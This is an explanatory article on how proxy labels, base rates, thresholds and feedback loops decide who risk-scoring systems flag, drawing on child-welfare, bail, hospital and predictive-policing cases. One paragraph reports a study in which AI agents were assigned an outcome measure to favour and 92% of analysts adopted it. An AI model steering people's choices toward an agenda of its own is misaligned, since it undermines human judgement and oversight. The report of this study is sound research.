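# How labels, base rates and thresholds decide who is flagged by systems that classify people

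## How does a person's record become a flag?

Many public bodies and companies use statistical systems to pick out people for attention. A court wants to know which defendants will miss their hearing, a hospital which patients are developing sepsis, and a welfare office which claimants are cheating. None of them can look closely at everyone, so a model gives each person a number and the system marks the people whose numbers are high. This mark, called a *flag*, triggers or invites an action, such as an investigation, a treatment, a stay in jail or, where an army runs the system, an attack. More than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use such tools when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

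The *operator* runs the system and acts on its flags. The *developer* builds it, and is often a different organisation. Between them they make three choices that largely determine whom the system flags: what counts as a positive case in the data the model learns from, which population the operator scores, and how high a score must be to produce a flag.

### One family's path through a system

Suppose a teacher calls the child-protection line of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about a nine-year-old who keeps coming to school hungry. A call screener has to decide whether to send an investigator or dismiss the report. Since 2016, screeners have used a model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help them decide. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how it works.

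The screener first matches the names in the report against the county's databases. The household's records in those databases supply the *features*, the facts that a model takes as input, such as the number of earlier reports. The original Allegheny model had 800 features available. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, uses only nine, including age at arrest, past convictions and past failures to appear in court.

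To learn what the features mean for a child's future, the model needs past cases with recorded outcomes. The developers used nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and gave each one a *label*, positive or negative. The county wants to know whether a child will come to serious harm. This is the *target outcome*, the thing the operator wants to know about a person. Like almost every such system, the tool has no direct record of its target outcome to learn from. Its label instead records whether a judge ordered the child's removal from home within two years of the report. This is a *proxy label*, a recorded event that a model learns to predict in place of the target outcome. The first version of the tool also predicted whether there would be another report about the same child. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.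 The department's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is the target outcome, not the label.

In training, the next step, a learning algorithm searches the labelled cases for patterns that connect features to labels. The resulting model takes the features of a case whose outcome is not yet known, such as the teacher's report, and returns a *score*, a number that the operator uses to rank people or estimate a probability. Allegheny's scores run from 1 to 20.

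The county has attached rules to these numbers. A *threshold* is the score at or above which the system flags a person. In Allegheny it is 18, provided that a child under 16 lives in the household. When a score reaches the threshold, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. A score of 12 or less brings up a "low-risk protocol" and a default of dismissal, but only if every child in the home is at least seven. The nine-year-old could fall under either rule. If the same child had a four-year-old brother, the county's age rule would prevent the low-risk default, however low the model's score.

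Finally a person acts. Supervisors may override both defaults and regularly do, and the investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

### Where labels come from

Developers tend to start with the data they have and then define the outcome to predict, although a textbook would have them define the outcome first. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they built labels from existing data, balancing validity against convenience. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the blood measurements in the dataset. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the same person would have worried more about the switch in a clinic.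 Several interviewees had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, but none had an equally firm one for validity, which no single number can measure.

The choice of label matters because a different label can put different people at the top of the list. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer staff live further out and depend on bad transport, this definition counts against them even when they do better work than their colleagues.

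### Two meanings of "proxy"

The literature uses the word "proxy" in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a label that stands in for something else, such as the cost of care for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, or a supervisor's review for job performance. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) uses it for a feature that reveals a protected trait, as a postal code can reveal race in a segregated city. Tschantz notes that using reconviction to stand for reoffending "could be called 'proxying'" as well, but sets it aside as a separate matter.

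Deleting race or sex from the data does little because other features are correlated with them. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a slight correlation with being female. One such feature is almost useless for predicting a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many of them, and a model can combine them to predict sex with good accuracy. A model trained without the protected trait can therefore end up nearly equivalent to one trained with it.

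Problems with a model's inputs and problems with the label it predicts need different repairs. For example, a model might predict arrests using a person's postal code and other information. Removing the postal code doesn't close any gap between arrests and crimes, because the model still predicts arrests. If a better measure of crime replaces arrests as the label, the model still uses the postal code.

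### A score is not yet a probability

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives defendants a score from 1 to 6 for the chance of missing court and another from 1 to 6 for the chance of a new arrest. The same score can correspond to different risks in different counties' tables. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* lists a 70% likelihood of staying free of arrest for a new-arrest score of 6, which means a 30% risk of arrest. The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the court and probation department of Calaveras County, California, lists a 47% likelihood for the same score, which means a 53% risk.

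A system has good *calibration* if, of the people to whom it assigns a probability of 20%, about 20% turn out positive. If Boone County borrowed the Californian table, its judges would read 53% where their own table has 30%. It is normal for a county to borrow figures at the start. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, the initiative that supports courts using the PSA, warns that a new county cannot know its own success rates until it has used the tool and analysed the results. Until then, it suggests looking at figures from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA.

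Defendants with the same scores can be treated differently depending on where each county drew the lines between release levels. In Boone County, someone with a 2 for missing court and a 4 for new arrest is placed on Release Level 2, with check-ins at least twice a month. In Calaveras, the same scores lead to Level 1, with no check-ins, even though the printed risk of arrest for a 4 is higher there (32%, against 22% in Boone).

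### The arithmetic for 100,000 people

The *base rate* is the share of the scored population that is truly positive under a stated definition, so the same population can have different base rates under different definitions. In Pierce County, Washington, APPR found that 32.5% of defendants released before trial missed a court date, 29.3% had a new arrest and 8.3% had a new arrest for violence.

Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are positive, a base rate of 1%. The system correctly flags 80% of the positives, or 800 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000, or 4,950 people. It flags 5,750 people in all.

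Three measures describe this result, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) sets them out in a common notation. The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative people whom the system flags, here 5%. The *miss rate* is the share of truly positive people whom it fails to flag, here 20%, or 200 people. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are truly positive, here 800 out of 5,750, or 14%. The two error rates are calculated among people with the same true status, and they matter most to the people being classified, such as a defendant who would never have reoffended and wants to know the odds of being held anyway. Precision is calculated among flagged people, so it matters to an investigator with a list of names, about six in seven of which are false positives in this case.

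Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the system classifies 94,850 people (95%) correctly, while a system that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly.

Suppose the operator, which had counted only serious fraud, widens the definition to include careless errors on the form, so that 3,000 of the same 100,000 people are positive. The developer relabels the old cases and retrains the system, and its error rates stay the same. The system now catches 2,400 of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the remaining 97,000 people, or 4,850. Of the 7,250 flags, 33% are correct.

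If we return to the narrow definition and lower the threshold, the system might catch 90% of the positives with a 10% false positive rate. It would then flag 900 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly, 10,800 in all, and precision would fall to 8%. The lower threshold would catch another 100 true cases and add 4,950 false alarms.

| | Truly positive | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | All flags | Precision |
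|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 5,750 | 14% |
| Wider definition | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 4,850 | 7,250 | 33% |
| Lower threshold | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,800 | 8% |

The second row deserves some suspicion. Precision has more than doubled, and an operator could report this as progress, yet the model separates positives from negatives no better than it did. It has an easier target because there are more positives to hit. Anyone who still cares only about serious fraud is no better off: the 7,250 flags can contain at most the original 1,000 serious cases, which caps precision by the old definition at 14%. Retraining isn't even necessary for the effect. If the operator keeps the original list of 5,750 names and merely loosens the definition, every correct flag stays correct and some of the wrong ones become right, so precision can only rise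 or stay where it is. (Identical error rates after retraining are a simplification. Careless errors may be easier or harder to predict than fraud.)

Changing the population affects the calculation in the same way as changing the definition. If the operator scores a different 100,000 people, of whom 3,000 are positive under the narrow definition, and the error rates stay the same, precision is again 33%. Unlike changing the definition, this helps the investigator, because more of the people flagged meet the narrow definition, but the model is still no better.

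### Who controls which choice

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, distinguish the person who builds a prediction from the person who decides what to do with it, and observe that the two often work in different departments or even different companies. The developer usually picks the label, working with the data the agency can supply. The agency usually decides whom to score and where to set the threshold, often based on its budget or on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A front-line user makes none of these choices and decides only whether to act on a given flag.

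The PSA illustrates this division. Its developers set the nine factors and the events it predicts. A local team, which normally includes judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, fills in the grid that turns scores into conditions of release, and the judge in each case may depart from the grid. In practice, the division can be less clear. Liu and colleagues point out that many agencies lack the data or staff to build their own model. An agency that buys a finished product also gets the developer's label, whether or not anyone there has examined it.

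Developers have begun to leave part of the choice of what to predict to AI models that write code for them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic on building risk predictors, including one for child welfare. The right target in the child-welfare task was the risk a child would face if the agency did nothing. Past records don't show this risk directly, because they include children whom the agency had already helped. Without a hint in the prompt, code from the six older models never accounted for this, and code from the five newer ones did so in 23% of answers. When the prompt spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the code was right 99–100% of the time. Human review may not catch the remaining errors. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which each expert analyst's AI agent was randomly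 assigned an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure.

Front-line staff use their own judgement about whether to follow a flag. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff went along with 61% of the automatic flags for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018. During the tool's first year, a fault caused it to display some wrong scores, and the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, evidently because they had other information and used it. But in 2022 interviews summarised by the county's Department of Human Services, Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted them, and that some reran the tool with slightly altered entries to find out.

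## What does a model learn when the true outcome is not recorded?

A fault in the label is harder to notice than a wrongly displayed score like those in Allegheny, because developers test a model by comparing its scores with the labels of cases it has not seen. If those labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels, the model passes the test.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment for finding problems that such tests miss. Chouldechova and colleagues, who applied it to child-welfare models, call it the Oracle Test. The analyst imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly, then lists any remaining concerns about using it. For a model that predicts removal from home, the list might include children who are seriously harmed but never come to a judge's attention. More data or a better algorithm would not shorten the list, because the imagined model already predicts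 the label perfectly.

### A perfect model of the wrong outcome

In a simple case, the target outcome Y and the proxy label Y' are both yes-or-no. Everyone with a positive label is truly positive, but some true positives go unrecorded. If the records capture a share *r* of the true positives, someone whose true risk is *p* has a chance of *r* × *p* of getting a positive label, and a perfect model of Y' gives this number as the score.

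Suppose Anna belongs to a group for which *r* is 90%, and Beth to one for which it is 50%. Anna's true risk is 20% and Beth's is 30%. The model gives Anna a score of 18% and Beth a score of 15%. It is perfectly calibrated for Y', since 15% of the people with Beth's score get a positive label. But it ranks Anna above Beth, although Beth's true risk is higher. If the operator sets the threshold at 16%, the system flags Anna but not Beth. That threshold corresponds to a true risk of about 18% in Anna's group and 32% in Beth's.

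More data of the same kind doesn't move the model's estimate closer to Beth's true risk of 30%, because half of the positives are missing from the larger dataset too. With a thousand cases like hers, the estimate will typically be within about one percentage point of 15%, and with a million, within a few hundredths of a point.

If the records captured 50% of positives in both groups, Anna would score 10% and Beth 15%. Both scores would be too low but in the right order, so an operator who could select only a hundred people would still pick the right hundred. The order goes wrong because the recording rate differs between the groups. This is an example of *label bias*, a systematic difference between the proxy label and the target outcome that is larger for some kinds of people than for others.

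Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a more general definition. Take the best possible model of Y', one that knows each person's group as well as their other features, and call its score *s*. The label is biased if people from different groups with the same score have different average values of Y:

E[Y | *s*, group A] ≠ E[Y | *s*, group B]

In the example, a score of 15% corresponds to a true risk of 17% in Anna's group and 30% in Beth's. An auditor who had only Y' would find nothing wrong, because 15% of the people with that score get a positive label in both groups.

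### Four causes

Some labels measure something other than the target outcome. A hospital bill, for example, records treatment rather than illness. Even complete and accurate bills wouldn't measure illness, so a developer who wants to predict it would need a different label.

Other labels measure roughly the right thing, but only for people who are checked. A diabetes diagnosis is good evidence of the disease, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes without being diagnosed. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, list underdiagnosis among people with poor medical care as one source of biased labels. Surveillance can instead produce extra records, as happens with arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Correcting these biases requires checking everyone equally thoroughly, which usually costs more than changing a column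 in a dataset.

A third cause is an earlier decision that determined whose outcomes could be observed. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if it released the defendant. Guerdan and colleagues call labels recorded in this way *selective labels*, a term from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but the judge meets them and notices who has a steady job or a relative willing to drive them to court. The judge releases the 60 who seem most reliable, and six of them miss their hearing. Of the 40 who stay in jail, 20 would have missed theirs if released. A model trained on the released defendants learns a risk of 10% for this kind of record, but the risk across all 100 is 26%. A court that relied on the model's score to release all of them would see 16 more missed hearings than it expected.

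The missing labels bias the model because the judge picked the 60 using information that also predicts the outcome and that the model doesn't have. Statisticians call this *confounding*. If the judge had picked the 60 by lottery, the missing labels would not have caused this bias, because the released defendants would have resembled the others.

Finally, the operator's help may have changed the outcome. Suppose a school wants to predict which pupils will fail without tutoring. Among 100 pupils with poor attendance, half would fail if left alone. The school tutored 80 of them, which cut their failure rate to 10%. Eight of the tutored pupils failed, as did ten of the other 20. Another 100 pupils have good attendance but weak marks. A quarter would fail if left alone, and the school tutored none. A model trained on these records puts the risk at 18% for the poor attenders and 25% for the others.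 If the school then tutors the pupils with the highest predicted risk, it takes help away from those who most need it. Guerdan and colleagues cite a general result by Coston and colleagues that models trained on observed outcomes underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond best to help.

Guerdan and colleagues arrange these problems in a causal diagram, in which arrows run from a person's circumstances to the decision, the outcome and the label. They group the first two causes as *measurement error*, which can affect any label. Selective labels, intervention effects and confounding arise only if there is an arrow from the decision to the outcome. Bail, child protection and medical treatment have this arrow, but estimating the calories in a meal does not, because the estimate doesn't change the meal.

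The diagram also separates choosing a measurement, which is an assumption about how the recorded data relate to Y, from training a model to predict that measurement. Developers often treat the two as one step. Held-back cases can show whether the model predicts the measurement well, but they can't test the measurement itself, because nobody recorded Y for them either. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that assume Y and Y' are the same.

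### The hospital algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. Outside researchers rarely get more than a product's outputs, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

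The data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, their primary-care doctor received background information and a request to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm's features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It predicted that spending well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

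Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. These counts depend on patients seeing a doctor, so if Black patients were diagnosed less often, the true gap would be wider than the counts suggest. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

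This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that race also affects care more directly. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. The health system also spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

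Leaving race out of the features didn't prevent any of this, because the features included the previous year's costs, which were low for patients who had received little care.

#### Two estimates of the effect on enrolment

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

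This measures the size of the gap but is a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The swaps only replaced White patients with Black patients. They also used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which cannot be known in advance.

A second experiment gives a better idea of what changing the label can achieve. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, using the same features and method but a different label for each. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They then looked at the 3% of patients in the remaining third of the data whom each model scored highest.

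| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The largest difference in any of the three performance columns is 4.4 percentage points, while the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A developer comparing labels on accuracy alone might have thought the choice of label unimportant.

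### What happened after the study

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, features and training process but used a new label that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

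The two sides planned to build improved health measures into a later version of the product. Obermeyer also hoped that other manufacturers would run basic audits "before their product touches a real patient", according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The 84% comes from a calculation on existing records, so it doesn't measure how many more Black patients any hospital later enrolled.

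New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. They called the results unlawful and told the company to stop using the product or provide evidence against the study. UnitedHealth had already said that the score was only one of many pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important.

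The hospital's enrolment records allow a rough test of this defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands, the figure would have been 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so the comparison doesn't isolate doctors' judgement, but it gives little sign that doctors were correcting the score.

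Obermeyer and colleagues couldn't publish the patients' records, so they released an artificial dataset with the same structure. Mhasawade and colleagues used it to test a repair that might seem sensible if cost were the right label. They trained a cost model without race and found that White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, which looks like a calibration error that overstates the needs of Black patients. Adding race as a feature corrected this, and the two groups' costs became equal at the hospital's 55th-percentile threshold. But the gap in chronic conditions widened. With race as an input, the model learned that Black patients cost less than White patients with similar records, and it lowered their scores.

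The study could detect this only because it had a second outcome to compare with cost, and it assumed that chronic conditions were an unbiased measure of health. How to recognise a biased label without such a comparison is an open question, according to the study.

### When cost is a reasonable label

Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

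For some operators, cost is the target outcome. An insurer setting aside money for next year's bills needs to predict what each patient will cost, however unfair the reasons. For that purpose Y and Y' are the same, and the algorithm's predictions were about equally accurate for both races. The same score becomes biased when a hospital uses it to decide who needs a nurse. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare, made a similar point when she asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She also noted that the study covered a single medical centre. The manufacturer's analysis largely resolves this second objection for the scores, but it doesn't show how other hospitals used them.

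Total cost isn't the best label even when the only goal is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mostly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An operator interested only in savings should therefore focus on avoidable costs. The top group chosen by a model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, against 18.7% for the total-cost model, and was 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%. On these figures, the hospital could have pursued savings more effectively and enrolled more Black patients.

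Even avoidable cost is a stand-in for what the operator wants to know, which is how much difference enrolment would make to each patient. Some emergencies will happen however many nurses are assigned, and the patient with the highest bills may not be the one whose bills the programme can reduce. Instead of measuring the difference enrolment makes, health systems usually assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. This assumption can fail in other fields too. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on pupils' success.

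### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

The hospital study concerns one label in one setting. To see how much harm label bias does more generally, Ceccon and colleagues introduced it into seven well-known datasets. The positive label usually stood for something that benefits a person, such as a good credit rating or a diagnosis that would lead to treatment. In the training data, they changed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

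They mainly measured the gap between the two groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model finds. They also measured how well the other features reveal a person's group, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for their simplest models and, for the two sets of medical images, neural networks.

| Dataset and groups compared | How well features reveal the group | Gap with no labels changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
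|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Community crime rates, by ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Credit, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

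Changing a fifth of the labels in the income data raised the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 points. In the reoffending and employment data, even changing all the labels made no statistically significant difference to the gap. The features in these two datasets are also the least predictive of a person's group.

A model can give Beth's group lower scores than Anna's only if something in the data distinguishes the two groups. If nothing does, the model learns a blend of their recording rates and applies it to everyone. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by removing the features that most revealed group membership, one at a time, and found that the changed labels then had less effect on the gap.

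Bad labels can still do harm when the gap between the groups is small. In the employment data, the model found fewer of the true positives in *both* groups as the researchers changed more labels. The changed labels led to errors for people whose own labels were correct, which a measure that only compares the groups doesn't capture.

These experiments are simpler than real conditions. The researchers chose at random which labels to change, whereas gaps in real records tend to be concentrated in some groups, such as patients without a regular doctor. The test labels were "unbiased" only in the sense that the researchers had not altered them, so the reoffending data still had any faults in the original records.

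Ceccon and colleagues also tested collecting more examples from the disadvantaged group, a common remedy for unfair models. They compared models trained with the whole group and models trained with none of it. When the labels were intact, including the group had no consistent effect on the gap. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these differences were within the normal variation between runs. The clearest difference was in the income data by marital status, where leaving out unmarried people reduced the gap by 13 points, give or take 6. The researchers warn against treating this as a reason to exclude anyone. Where carefully labelled data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using the data to test the model rather than train it.

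## What do police risk lists measure when they are built on arrests?

An arrest is a record of what the police did. Before an offence can lead to an arrest, a victim has to report it or an officer has to see it. The police then have to identify a suspect, find that person and decide to make the arrest. American victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, according to a survey cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). In the 16 states the paper covers, police made an arrest in about half of the assaults they knew about. If both figures hold for the same assaults, roughly one assault in five ends in an arrest.

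As with Anna and Beth, a low share distorts the ranking only if the share differs between kinds of people, and how much it differs depends heavily on the offence.

### Arrests for violence

Researchers who test the risk tools used by courts often count only new arrests for violence, which they regard as the fairest available measure of offending. Officers have much less choice about whether to pursue someone for a stabbing than about where to search for drugs. In national surveys, the racial mix of the attackers whom victims describe also roughly matches that of the people police arrest for the same crimes. Earlier studies of reported violence found that police arrested Black offenders less often than White ones, which counts against the idea that prejudice inflates the arrest figures for Black people.

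Fogliato and colleagues checked this argument against about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The reports can include an offender's race even when police made no arrest, because victims and witnesses describe the offender. The researchers could therefore calculate how often a reported offence led to an arrest.

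| Offence | Share of White offenders arrested | Share of Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

Offenders in the two groups have similar arrest rates for murder and rape, but White offenders are much more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault.

Across Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults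 by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate reduced the statewide rate for Black offenders far more.

Suppose a man in Nashville and a man in Memphis each have a 30% chance of committing an assault that someone reports. The chance that each man commits such an assault and the police arrest him for it is about 16% in Nashville and 8% in Memphis. A model trained on arrests from the whole state would rate people like the Nashville man as twice as dangerous, if its inputs distinguished defendants in the two cities.

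For these offences, then, arrests would tend to understate the risk that Black offenders pose compared with White offenders. One explanation for this gap that Fogliato and colleagues consider is that police put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, since at least four-fifths of most kinds of violence in the data involved an offender and a victim of the same race. Another is that people who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data contain no measure of police effort and little about cooperation, so they can't show whether either explanation is right. Differences in reporting may also contribute. If some police forces fail to submit reports of crimes that led to no arrest, their recorded arrest rates will be too high.

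The researchers tried to estimate a single correction factor for race to apply to the arrest data, using a regression that accounted for the victim's age and injuries, weapons, the setting and other details. The estimated link between race and arrest changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they weighted most heavily. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was White, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black.

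Arrest rates vary by type of offence as well as by place. Police made arrests in about a quarter of reported rapes and more than half of aggravated assaults. A tool that predicts "any violent arrest" will therefore give a lower risk score to a man who is likely to commit rape than to one who is equally likely to commit an assault. Records of past arrests, which are among the most common inputs to these tools, have the same gaps.

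### How patrols produce their own evidence

Police records of drug offences depend much more on where officers look than records of robberies do, because robbery victims often call the police and people who buy drugs rarely do. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared Oakland's police records with an estimate of where drug users lived, which they made by applying national health survey results to a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

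Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold forecasts of where crime would happen. Black residents were about twice as likely as White residents to live where the algorithm would have sent extra patrols, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

When police patrol according to a forecast based on their own records, they can produce new records that support the next forecast. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of drug crime. The police have 60 records from North and 40 from South because they used to patrol North more.

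1. The department divides 100 patrols in proportion to the records, so North gets 60 and South gets 40.
2. One patrol in ten finds an offence, wherever it goes. Officers add six records from North and four from South.
3. The totals are now 66 and 44. North still has 60% of the records, so it gets 60% of the next patrols.

The old imbalance persists, and each new batch of records seems to confirm it. If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, North has 160 records after ten rounds and the other district has 40. North's share has risen from 60% to 80%, even though crime in the two districts has stayed equal.

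*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the proportional rule mathematically, representing crime records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. The colour of the ball drawn determines which district the officer visits, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour. If crime rates are equal, the long-run split of visits between the districts is random, weighted by the number of balls of each colour at the start. If the rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the visits. For example, if a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B, patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52% of the visits, but the urn model eventually gives it 100%.

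That proof concerns the very long run. By a rough calculation from the same model, a city that started with 100 records from each district would collect about 300,000 in all before B had twice as many as A. Larger differences in crime speed this up, as does discarding old records, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, with old records gradually dropping out. Patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have made 57% of their visits to the busier area, but the simulated patrols converged on visiting only that area.

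Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, the formula gives B about 54% of the patrols, close to the correct 52%. This calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crimes in proportion to how many occur, which Ensign and colleagues consider generous. When they simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many resident reports in the data.

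#### PredPol's reply

According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said it left drug crime out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study used none of the company's own predictions. It also reports that a Los Angeles study by PredPol's founders found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol.

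Lum answered several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. The Oakland records included reported drug crimes that led to no arrest, so they resembled the data PredPol used. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with health surveys. The feedback result did not depend on the survey. In a further simulation, they had assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and its forecasts for those places rose further and further above those for other places.

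The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop would work rather than how strong it is in any city. The Los Angeles comparison doesn't settle the question either, because human analysts often use the same records as the software, and gaps in those records could lead both to similar arrests.

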